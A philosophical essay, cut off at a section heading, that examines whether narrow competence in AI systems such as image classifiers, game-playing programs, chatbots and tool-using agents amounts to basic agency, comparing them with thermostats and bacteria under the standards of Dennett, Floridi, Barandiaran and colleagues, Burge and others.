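# Whether Narrow AI Competence Counts as Basic Agency

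## What is being asked, and of which systems

Agency is the capacity to act. Adult humans have an elaborate form of it, and many philosophers and biologists attribute some agency to far simpler creatures. A bacterium that swims toward nutrients and away from harmful substances, for example, seems to act toward a goal. Basic agency, which many authors call minimal agency, is the lowest grade of this capacity. A system has it if it acts on its surroundings toward goals and adjusts to what happens. Philosophers disagree about whether any artificial intelligence (AI) system does this, even one that plays a game or writes programs well.

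Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that although today's AI systems perform impressively in narrow domains, none comes close to the standard of basic agency that a bacterium meets. They attribute this to the systems' fixed objectives and training, and leave open that a future system might qualify. The paper reappeared in 2026 as a book chapter, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, with the same conclusion.

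Their claim depends on distinguishing competence from agency. Narrow competence is high performance on a bounded kind of task, whatever produces it. "Narrow" describes the task, so a general-purpose model that translates, summarises and writes code can have narrow competence at each. A pocket calculator has narrow competence at arithmetic, but nobody thinks this makes it an agent. The open question is whether the much richer competence of a Go program or a language model brings agency with it.

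### Two senses of "agent"

Part of the disagreement is verbal. In computer science the usual starting point is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, whose chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Software qualifies as easily as a robot does: its percepts are keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. An agent's behaviour is then a function

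f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible percept histories and A is the set of available actions. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and one complete rule for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. That is already an agent. So is a thermostat, which appears beside humans and robots in Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book.

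Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could treat a calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

Engineers have since tightened the term, but they don't agree on how. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the lack of consensus to the early days of the field, and avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reserves "AI agent" for compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a stricter definition that requires four components, (G, Π,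 M, E): goals, a policy generator that produces courses of action, persistent memory, and an environment the system interacts with in a continuing loop. A thermostat would fail that test, but a program pursuing objectives that its user specified would pass, and many philosophers hesitate to call such a program an agent.

The word has a more demanding meaning in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and reports that the standard conception explains action through intention. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar has acted, because what she did was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The standard theory then explains intentional action as behaviour caused in the right way by mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions, which a bacterium presumably lacks. Elisabeth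 Pacherie observes that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency. The entry therefore allows for more basic kinds, including the minimal agency of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who define an agent as a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal.

The key terms in that definition are "by itself" and "goal". A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but the householder picked the temperature. We could say that the thermostat regulates the room, or that the householder regulates it using the thermostat. The textbook definition doesn't require a choice between these descriptions, but the philosophical one does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, yet describes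 it as notoriously hard to find principles that settle whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has any. Calling a product "agentic" does not help settle the question. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, warns that agency means something rather different in philosophy and ethics from what the technical label conveys.

### Grades of agency

Reflective agency is a level above basic agency. A reflective agent examines and revises its own goals. Formosa and colleagues call this autonomous agency, and they require that the agent set and reorder its own goals, choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be able to reflect critically on the values that guide it. One influential account, which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is based on second-order desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Moral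 agents are those whom others can justifiably hold responsible. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts with a purpose, but it does not deserve blame for theft.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo draws the levels differently. At a symposium held by the AI research consortium IVADO in May 2026, he put intentional agency, which involves beliefs, desires and intentions, between minimal agency and the rational agency of adult humans. According to the conference report (Facal 2026, in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*), he also cautioned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, since people are shaped too, by their biology and upbringing.

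Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that agency can be measured on a single scale. They describe it as a profile across seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning from feedback, each of which comes in degrees. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to agency, as long as we keep in mind how limited their profiles are. If they are right, a disagreement about basic agency may be about where on several scales the word begins to apply.

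Consciousness is not usually treated as a condition of basic agency. Bacteria find food without conscious awareness, and Formosa and colleagues conclude that basic agency does not necessarily require it. Anyone who grants basic agency to bacteria therefore cannot deny it to a machine merely because the machine feels nothing. Some dispute that consciousness is unnecessary, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) treats the need for phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, as a matter of continuing debate. Positions divide more sharply over moral agency. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that accepts sufficiently complex functional organisation as enough for moral agency, and another that says current machines lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Whether a system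 has moral standing, meaning that others owe it something for its own sake, is a separate question.

### How the systems learn

Whether a machine adjusts to what happens depends partly on how and when it learns. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a training algorithm changes the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Developers normally don't change the weights after training ends.

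In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the word "cat". The algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network's answer does not affect which photograph comes next.

In reinforcement learning, the system receives an observation oₜ at each time step t, takes an action aₜ, and gets back a numerical reward rₜ and a new observation. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that raises its total reward over time. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that the environment need not reveal which action would have been best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts learning how to act with predicting an output. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), agency enters the learning problem here because what the system can observe, and so what it can learn, depends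 on its own behaviour.

Training by reward is different from situated interaction, even if the two often occur together. In situated interaction, a system's outputs continually change its surroundings, and the changed surroundings shape its next outputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that one can recast a classifier as a reinforcement learner with one action for each class. Such a learner would collect rewards but have no influence over which photograph came next.

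Developers train language models with a mixture of methods. They first train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across enormous amounts of text. They then refine it with supervised examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. When in use, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists context windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Text inside the window can change the model's next output without changing its weights.

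### Four kinds of system

Most of the dispute concerns four kinds of system, which differ in whether their outputs affect their later inputs and in what still changes after training.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Do outputs affect later inputs? | What changes after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | An image | A label | No | Nothing |
| Game-player trained by reinforcement learning | A screen or board position | A move | Yes, within the game | Usually nothing |
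| Chatbot | The conversation so far | Text | Yes, through the conversation | The context, not the weights |
| Language model in a loop with tools and memory | Instructions, tool results, stored notes | Text, including commands that other software carries out | Yes, through files, websites and other surroundings | The context and the memory, usually not the weights |

AlexNet is a standard example of an image classifier. *Fathom* (2016) credits it with showing that an automatically trained network could beat hand-tuned classifiers by a substantial margin. Chai and Railton note that people do not typically consider such systems agents, since they take no action beyond predicting and categorising. A proposed standard for agency that counts AlexNet as an agent is therefore probably too loose.

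DQN, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to win dozens of Atari video games from pixels and scores alone, and sometimes beat human experts. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) explains that the network takes in a screen image o and, for each available action a, outputs a number Q(o, a) that estimates the total reward that will follow from taking it. In ordinary play, the program picks the action with the highest number. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes how the game emulator then advances the game and returns a new screen and score, so a badly timed jump affects what the network has to deal with next. Board games work in much the same way. AlphaGo improved at Go by playing large numbers of games against itself, and its successor AlphaZero reached championship level without learning from any human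 games. Once its weights are frozen, a program of this sort plays unfamiliar opponents with the policy it already has.

A chatbot's outputs shape its later inputs in two ways. Each token it produces joins the text from which it predicts the next one, and the user reads the reply and writes back. Chai and Railton nevertheless describe early versions of ChatGPT as only reacting to prompts. A plain chatbot, meaning a model with a conversation and nothing else, can affect the world beyond the conversation only through a person, such as a user who cooks the recipe or posts the letter. The plain chatbot is now a simplified case, because commercial chatbots have more components. ChatGPT, for example, now combines several models with web access and links to other applications.

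The same model becomes what the industry calls an AI agent when developers add tools and memory. The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, carries out the commands the model writes, puts the results into its context and prompts it for the next step. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks for a cinema ticket, and the system checks schedules and reviews, consults what it has stored about the user's tastes, and buys the ticket. Each search result affects the next query, and the purchase leaves one fewer seat for sale. Stored notes can also change how the system behaves a week later, even though the model's weights stay the same. Some developers go further with test-time training, which lets a model adapt during a task.

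There is disagreement about whether stored notes count as adjustment or only as a longer input to an unchanging mechanism. The function f : P* → A does not distinguish these cases, because a system that rewrites its own weights and one that rereads its notes both map a history to an action. Telling them apart requires looking at how each system works internally.

### Judging by architecture and judging by behaviour

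Philosophers of action usually ask when behaviour is something an agent does, such as raising a hand in greeting, and when it merely happens, as when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand rise. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that this question assumes there is an agent. The assumption is harmless for adult humans but in doubt for machines, and Wong distinguishes two ways of approaching the question of whether a machine is an agent.

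In an architectural approach, researchers start with systems that clearly are agents, ask what internal organisation gives them the capacity to act, and look for the same organisation elsewhere. They have variously picked out a faculty of reason, central control of the body, and a living thing's maintenance of itself. This approach risks chauvinism, because a machine might act by means of some organisation that no known agent has. In a behavioural approach, an observer asks whether the system behaves as if it were acting, or whether its behaviour makes sense only if one attributes beliefs and desires to it. This approach risks attributing agency to too many systems. Wong adds that people would withdraw an attribution of agency, however convincing the behaviour, if they discovered that nothing inside the system could plausibly support it. He concludes that neither approach is enough alone.

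In a conversation test by Jones and Bergen that Wong cites, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and actual humans to be human 67 percent of the time. On the architectural side, reinforcement learning makes a system's outputs sensitive to their consequences, which looks like having goals in some sense. Wong still withheld a verdict on ChatGPT, partly because it did poorly on abstract reasoning puzzles and partly because nobody understood how its training produced its abilities. The first reason is now weaker. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as matching or exceeding experts on standardised evaluations in many subjects, though they still failed at some basic tasks. The second reason remains, because better scores do not explain how training produces a system's abilities.

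Speakers at the IVADO symposium were divided in the same way. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, proposed goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour as workable indicators of agency. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replied in effect that behaving like an agent is no evidence of the beliefs and intentions that make agency possible.

The evidence is both behavioral and architectural. Experimenters have changed the surroundings of bacteria, wasps and game-playing programs to see whether they adjust, and have tested whether language models pursue goals. Observers have followed AI agents at work outside the laboratory. The architectural evidence concerns where a system's objective comes from and what changes inside it as it runs. There is also evidence that the people judging agency are not neutral. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel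 showed that viewers readily attribute agency to flat geometric figures that appear to move.

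## What philosophers require of a basic agent

A thermostat and a bacterium work in similar ways. The thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting such as 20 degrees, and turns the heater on or off. The heater changes the temperature, and the thermostat measures it again. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the thread-like appendages on its surface. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that the bacterium has no access to its own position. It registers only how the sugar concentration changes as it moves, and it adjusts how often its flagella reverse direction. Over time this tends to take it to where there is more sugar.

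A bacterium and a thermostat both sense something, respond, and then sense the result. But many philosophers are more willing to call the bacterium a basic agent, and they have proposed several standards that might justify this. The standards rest on different kinds of fact, so two people can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is a basic agent.

### Standards based on what a system does

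Daniel Dennett's standard is probably the easiest to meet. He distinguished three stances toward a system. From the physical stance, one looks at its physical properties, and from the design stance, at how its design makes it work. From the intentional stance, one attributes beliefs and desires to the system and works out what it would do if it had them. On this view, a system has goals if treating it as having goals predicts its behaviour well. Abel and colleagues summarise this as a claim about which systems it is most useful to understand as agents.

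If we attribute to a thermostat a desire for the room to be at 20 degrees and a belief that it is at 17, we can correctly predict that the heater will come on. But we could have made the same prediction from the design stance, just by knowing that the device closes a switch when the temperature drops below the setting. The thermostat therefore has a goal if accurate prediction is all we require, but the case for saying so is weak if the attribution must be more informative than a description of the mechanism.

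The bacterium meets Dennett's standard a little better. Someone who knows nothing about its chemistry can treat sugar as its goal and predict that it will end up near the sugar. A biochemist who knows how its receptors control its flagella could make the same prediction without assuming a goal, but the calculation would be longer. So by Dennett's standard, the two systems differ only in how much work we save by attributing a goal to them.

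Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also judge systems from the outside, but they attribute no mental states at all. They wanted to discuss whether software can do good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind. They give three guidelines for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
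- Adaptability: it can change its transition rules, which are the rules that determine how its state changes.

All three apply at a given "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer has chosen to take into account.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) requires an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The broader definition he starts from, any system that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment, would include earthquakes. He tests the three criteria on things that an observer watches through a video camera for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of them, and a human being, Alice, meets all three. A postbox is only interactive, a pendulum is only autonomous, and the solar system is autonomous and adaptable but doesn't interact with anything outside it.

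Floridi's table lists the thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, so it is not an agent. The lack of autonomy makes sense, because a thermostat changes its state only when the temperature changes. His reason for calling it adaptable is less clear, because the rule "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" stays the same however long the device runs. A few pages later, he describes a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and he finds it neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent either. He says a thermostat that had autonomy and could regulate its own criteria for operating would be an agent, and cites a 2011 newspaper review of the Nest learning thermostat.

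Changing the level of abstraction can change whether a system counts as an agent, as Floridi shows with Menace, a machine Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace learns to play noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the available moves, and an operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position to decide the machine's move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead played from each box used in the game. After a draw the operator duplicates those beads, and after a win quadruples them, so that with enough games Menace stops losing.

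Someone who watches Menace play a single game can see that it is interactive and autonomous, but not whether it is adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of choosing moves change with experience, so Menace meets all three criteria. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. The number of beads is then part of the machine's state and its transition rule never changes, so it is no longer an agent. Floridi says that commercial software, similarly, may be an agent to a customer who cannot read its code but not to a programmer who can.

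Like Menace, the bacterium is an agent at one level of description but not at another. It is interactive, since sugar affects its swimming and it consumes sugar. It is autonomous, since its flagella keep reversing even where the concentration is uniform. Its sensitivity to sugar also shifts with recent exposure, so an observer who sees only the swimming will see its rule of response change, and at that level it is an agent. A biochemist who also tracks the chemical changes at its receptors will see a fixed rule updating a state, so at that level it is not.

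This is a difficulty for the standard, because a detailed enough description would presumably remove adaptability from Alice as well. We therefore need some limit on detail. Floridi accepts that we need a reason for choosing a level, and that the reason must itself be justified. He conceals the code because most users can't see it. That may be a good enough reason for the ethics of consumer software, but it seems a strange basis for deciding whether a bacterium acts.

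The criteria also leave out goals. Floridi considered requiring them but decided against it, because artificial systems could meet the requirement anyway and it would complicate the analysis of groups and organisations. Without goals, the criteria may count too many things as agents. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria, and denies that existing AI systems are agents comparable to humans or other organisms.

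### Standards based on how a system is organised

Barandiaran and his co-authors work within the enactive approach, the view that mind and agency arise from a living body's self-maintaining exchange with its surroundings. They think most definitions of agency rely on intuitive notions such as perception, action and goal without explaining them. They propose three conditions a system must meet to do something by itself in accordance with a goal.

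Individuality means that the system itself makes the distinction between it and its environment. An observer can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one system called a workplace, but nothing about those objects makes them a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's individuality can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer would also have to be an individual and would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces and repairs its own membrane, whether or not anyone observes it.

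The condition of interactional asymmetry is that the system must be the source of its activity. The obvious way to spell this out is to say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements, and gliding seems to be an action. Another way is to measure statistically which side influences the other. This fails too, because a person falling off a cliff and a person diving from it are in almost the same physical situation except for a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by the system's ability to change the conditions of its exchange with the environment:

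dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, Q is the set of conditions on their interaction, and p is the part of Q that the system can alter. The equations for S and E are symmetric, since each state affects the other. The asymmetry is in the equation for p, where the change depends on the system's own state, but only during some interval T. For example, a diver uses her muscles to put herself in free fall, and then gravity pulls her down.

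Normativity is the requirement that the system act according to norms of its own. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors aren't directed at any goal, so they aren't actions. Having norms also makes it possible to fail, which a planet following the laws of physics cannot do. A living system's norms come from its precariousness, meaning that it will fall apart unless it keeps acting to sustain itself. Some events are therefore good or bad for it, regardless of what an observer wants.

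A system must meet all three conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one acting. A cell undergoing passive osmosis may benefit from it without doing anything. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three, because its metabolism produces its membrane and drives its flagella, and swimming brings it the sugar that its metabolism depends on.

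Under the full definition, a system is an agent, for a particular coupling with an environment, if and only if it meets two requirements. First, it must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network as a whole must also depend on conditions in its environment. Second, the system must change its coupling with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that make it up.

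Barandiaran and colleagues do not use the thermostat as an example, but their definition implies that it is not an agent. It fails on individuality because its sensor and switch do not produce or repair each other, and both would remain unchanged if separated. It comes closer on asymmetry, since turning on a heater alters its exchange with the room. But the full definition also requires that this change help keep the thermostat going, and a warm room does not. The thermostat also fails on normativity, because the householder chose the temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a fixed function that someone else supplied.

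Letting the thermostat choose its own setting at random would not make it a basic agent, because it would still have no stake in the outcome. A room at 5 degrees would be no worse for it than a room at 20.

The definition does not restrict agency to living things. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves in the required way. They admit that their account is incomplete. For example, they do not know exactly how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole, or what to say about a reflex that helps an animal but operates independently of the rest of the animal.

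In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) gives another standard that looks beyond outward behaviour, which is that primitive agency is behaviour of the whole organism. When a bacterium swims, the whole cell moves, so swimming looks like a candidate for agency, unlike a chemical reaction at one receptor. The same standard could exclude the octopus's tentacle, since it is only part of an animal. The thermostat fails because it is not an organism.

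That last verdict leaves open which feature of organisms matters for agency and whether a machine could share it. Barandiaran and colleagues offer one candidate, a self-sustaining network. They too hold that the agent as a whole must drive its activity, and that a system controlled by an isolated module does not qualify.

### Where the verdicts differ

Here are the verdicts on the bacterium and the thermostat under each standard. The verdicts on the bacterium under Floridi's and Burge's standards, and on the thermostat under the last two, come from applying those criteria to the cases.

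| Standard | Thermostat | Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Condition that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Has a goal if accurate prediction is enough; doubtful if the attribution must add something | Has a goal on the same terms, with a slightly better case | None, only a difference in usefulness |
| Floridi | Not an agent | An agent if we observe only its behaviour | Autonomy |
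| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | An agent | Individuality and normativity |
| Burge | Not an agent | An agent, since the whole cell swims | Being an organism |

Three of the four standards exclude the thermostat, but they don't all agree about other cases. If a thermostat had an internal clock, turned the heating on before anyone woke up, and revised its schedule as it learned the household's habits, it would be an agent by Floridi's criteria. Barandiaran and colleagues would still reject it, as they reject the ordinary model, because it would have no stake in the temperature. A bacterium whose sensitivity to sugar never changed would lack the adaptability Floridi requires, but it would still be an agent by the enactive definition as long as it could keep itself alive by swimming to food.

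The standards differ because Dennett and Floridi consider what a system does, while Burge and the enactivists consider how it is organised. These philosophers also disagree about where a system's goals have to come from. Dennett's standard makes their origin irrelevant, Barandiaran and colleagues trace them to self-maintenance, and Fred Dretske, whose theory belongs with the arguments for machine agency, traces them to learning. A machine that behaved just like a bacterium in every test would therefore meet some of these standards and not others, and further observation of its behaviour would not settle the disagreement.

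The enactive position requires an agent's goals to be its own, but they can originate with other people, as many human norms do. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a social norm can become an individual's own if she internalises it, acts on it, and succeeds or fails by it, and they add that success or failure then has some effect on her. The thermostat's problem is that a cold room has no consequences for it. This version of the origin requirement seems to me the most defensible, because it does not hold machines to a standard of self-creation that people could not meet.

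### Kinds and degrees of agency

Some of this disagreement might disappear if agency were not all or nothing. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual choice is between a narrow notion of agency and a broad one, and that neither is much use for comparing artificial systems. The narrow notion is the standard theory of intentional action, which he takes from Donald Davidson, and he thinks no current machine meets its requirements. The broad notion comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, and he thinks every AI system meets it. Neither notion therefore distinguishes a humanoid robot from a piece of diagnostic software.

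Longin proposes a discrete scale with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow notion at the top, and other kinds of agency in between. One intermediate kind draws on the "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children and other primates can keep track of what others believe without a full concept of belief. An agent of this kind links the movements of objects to goals, registers where it encountered an object, and acts as if the object were still there. Longin thinks that neither ordinary rule-based programs nor ordinary learning systems meet these conditions, but that a future hybrid of the two might.

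His claim that every AI system meets the broad standard is open to challenge. On individuality, he says we can distinguish a system from its environment by its hardware or software, and a program must distinguish itself from its environment to interact with it. On asymmetry, he says the system spends computational resources. On normativity, he says programmers have given the system a goal, such as minimising error or maximising reward, so the condition holds trivially.

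But the conditions Barandiaran and colleagues set out in *Defining Agency* are stricter. They considered energy use as a test of asymmetry and rejected it because of the example of a gliding bird. They also ruled out goals that consist only of optimising a function set from outside. On Longin's reading, an ordinary thermostat would also pass, since it has a casing, uses electricity and has a setting. Longin has shown that AI systems meet a looser standard.

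The gradual view does not depend on that argument, and one could place the looser standard at a lower level. A more serious problem is that the levels must be ordered. Longin supposes that each higher kind of agency has stricter criteria than the ones below it. But the learning thermostat passes Floridi's test and fails the enactive one, while the bacterium with fixed sensitivity does the opposite. Neither standard is a stricter version of the other, so they can't both be levels on one scale. This favours Chai and Railton's idea that agency is a profile of several capacities over the idea that it is a single quantity.

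A scale also doesn't tell us where basic agency begins. Longin's intermediate kind doesn't help us classify the thermostat and the bacterium, because neither keeps track of where it last encountered an object. We would still have to decide whether both, one or neither belongs on the lowest level. The gradual view does let us give a more informative answer. We can say that the thermostat regulates a variable in response to feedback but does not maintain itself, rather than only that it "is not an agent".

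### How much depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that we can't decide whether a system is an agent by applying a standard alone. We first have to commit to what they call a reference frame, and the answer may change with the frame. They take their account of agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues but divide it into four conditions. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice.

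The boundary is the simplest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, for a program that learns with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole program, including its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that important quantities, including which policy is optimal, change with the boundary. The thermostat's goal comes from outside if we draw the boundary around the device alone, but from inside if we include the householder.

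To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we need a model of what causes what. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its collapse. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a formal method for finding agents in a causal model, and they noted that its result depends on which variables the model contains. The method finds an agent with one plausible choice of variables but not with another.

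Goals raise a different problem, because we can describe anything as having one. We could say that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues connect this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer the reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. If the reward R(s, a) is 0 for every state s and action a, then every policy earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with this reward. Researchers therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to exclude uninteresting answers. Dennett's criterion of usefulness is another such principle.

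Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes we count. A policy that assigns an action to each input looks adaptive because its output varies with its input, but we can also describe it as a fixed function that never adapts, because it always gives the same action for the same input. The thermostat turns on at 18 degrees and off at 22. Whether it is adjusting or just following an unchanging rule depends on what we mean by a change in behaviour. The same question arises for Menace and its beads.

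Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on such a commitment because each of its conditions does. They describe the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof for later work.

The argument about boundaries is the weakest of the four. It shows that an observer can divide a system from its environment in many ways, which Barandiaran and colleagues already accepted. They required the system to draw the boundary itself, through processes that depend on one another. A bacterium's membrane is a better boundary than a line through the middle of the cell, regardless of which we find convenient. Abel and colleagues restate the condition as requiring only that a boundary exist, so they do not answer this point.

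The enactive definition still leaves some choices to the modeller, even though Barandiaran and colleagues have tried harder than other philosophers to take the observer out of the definition. They say that terms like "dependence" and "maintenance" can take different forms in different cases, and that one body may contain several overlapping self-sustaining networks. They also concede that the modeller can often decide whether something counts as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as part of the interaction itself. This is very close to what Abel and colleagues claim about the source of action.

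The comparison with physics suggests that this need not make agency a matter of choice. A train passenger may be moving at zero kilometres per hour relative to her seat and at 100 relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but once we have chosen the frame, it is not up to us. Similarly, once we have said where the thermostat ends and what would count as adjustment, we can be right or wrong about whether it adjusts.

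Abel and colleagues also defend more limited claims than the word "arbitrary" suggests. They say that two plausible frames give opposite answers in some cases, or for many or nearly all systems. It doesn't follow that we can reverse every verdict on agency by switching to another plausible frame. To make the rock an agent, we need a frame in which rolling downhill counts as pursuing a goal, and we have little reason to accept such a frame. The thermostat's status changes under frames that serious people have proposed. The bacterium's status changes too, but mainly when we describe its chemistry in so much detail that humans would also stop being agents. A verdict that holds across all reasonable frames deserves more weight than one that depends on a single frame.

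Abel and colleagues leave open which frames are reasonable. They mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, which would favour Dennett's view. Someone who thinks that agency requires a stake in the outcome will prefer frames that follow the system's self-maintenance. The disagreement about standards would then continue as a disagreement about frames. I think the argument shows that anyone who calls a system an agent, or denies that it is one, should state the boundary, the variables, the test for having a goal and the kind of change that counts as adjustment, but not that all answers are equally good.

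Evidence can also narrow the choice. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour underdetermines reward "without intervention", and intervening is often easy. On a mild day, a working thermostat and a broken one stuck in the same position may do the same thing for hours, and we could attribute the same goal to both. If we open a window on a cold day, only the working thermostat will turn on the heating.

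## The case that current AI systems fall short

Formosa and colleagues argue in continuous prose that no current AI system is a basic agent. In steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A basic agent pursues aims of its own, changes its behaviour through experience, and does both in a continuing exchange between its body and its surroundings.
2. People outside an AI system fix its objectives through design and training.
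3. AI systems do not learn from what happens to them in real time. A chatbot responds to prompts and cannot go beyond its training.
4. AI systems have no body engaged in a two-way exchange with an environment.
5. Their goal-directedness is therefore only apparent.
6. No current AI system is therefore a basic agent.

The paper leaves open whether steps 2, 3 and 4 are each enough for the conclusion or are enough only together. Either way, the bacterium meets the paper's standard, so a step that would also disqualify the bacterium can't be what separates it from AI.

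### Testing the steps

Step 2 depends on what "pre-programmed" means. A washing machine is pre-programmed in the ordinary sense, because an engineer decided in advance when it fills, spins and drains. DQN, which plays Atari games, learned its moves through practice, so nobody chose them in advance. Language models are even less like the washing machine, because their training objective, predicting the next token, doesn't specify tasks involving recipes or cinema tickets.

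Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts that programmers now specify a system's task only indirectly, through large datasets and broad learning strategies. He replies that the task, however abstract, is still theirs, and that even the most capable language model cannot set its own goals. Step 2 therefore holds only as a claim about the standard of success. Developers choose which behavior training rewards, and users choose what the system should do. An AI agent may decide by itself to compare film reviews before buying a ticket, but that goal serves the user's goal. A bacterium's swimming likewise serves its survival, so the dispute is about where the highest-level goal comes from.

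Step 3 was a fair description of a plain chatbot in 2023 or 2024, whose weights stayed fixed while people used it. But it fits the bacterium rather well too. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, are firm believers in bacterial agency, yet they say that a bacterium can develop a new internal model of its world only through natural selection. Within its lifetime, a cell adjusts its sensitivity to sugar using machinery that stays the same. A chatbot does something similar when an earlier message changes its next answer and its weights don't change. If the cell's adjustment counts as adapting, it is hard to see why the chatbot's doesn't, and if adapting requires a new mechanism, both fail. (How much AI agents learn in use is a matter for observation.)

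Step 4 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a system is embodied if it senses and affects its surroundings. Early ChatGPT did neither outside the conversation, but *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) already noted that developers were connecting similar models to robots. On the strong reading, which comes from the enactive approach, a body must sustain itself through its exchange with the environment. A bacterium does this, but a robot does not, even if it has excellent cameras and arms. Of the three steps, only step 4 on the strong reading clearly separates the bacterium from every current AI system.

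### The criteria Formosa and colleagues borrow

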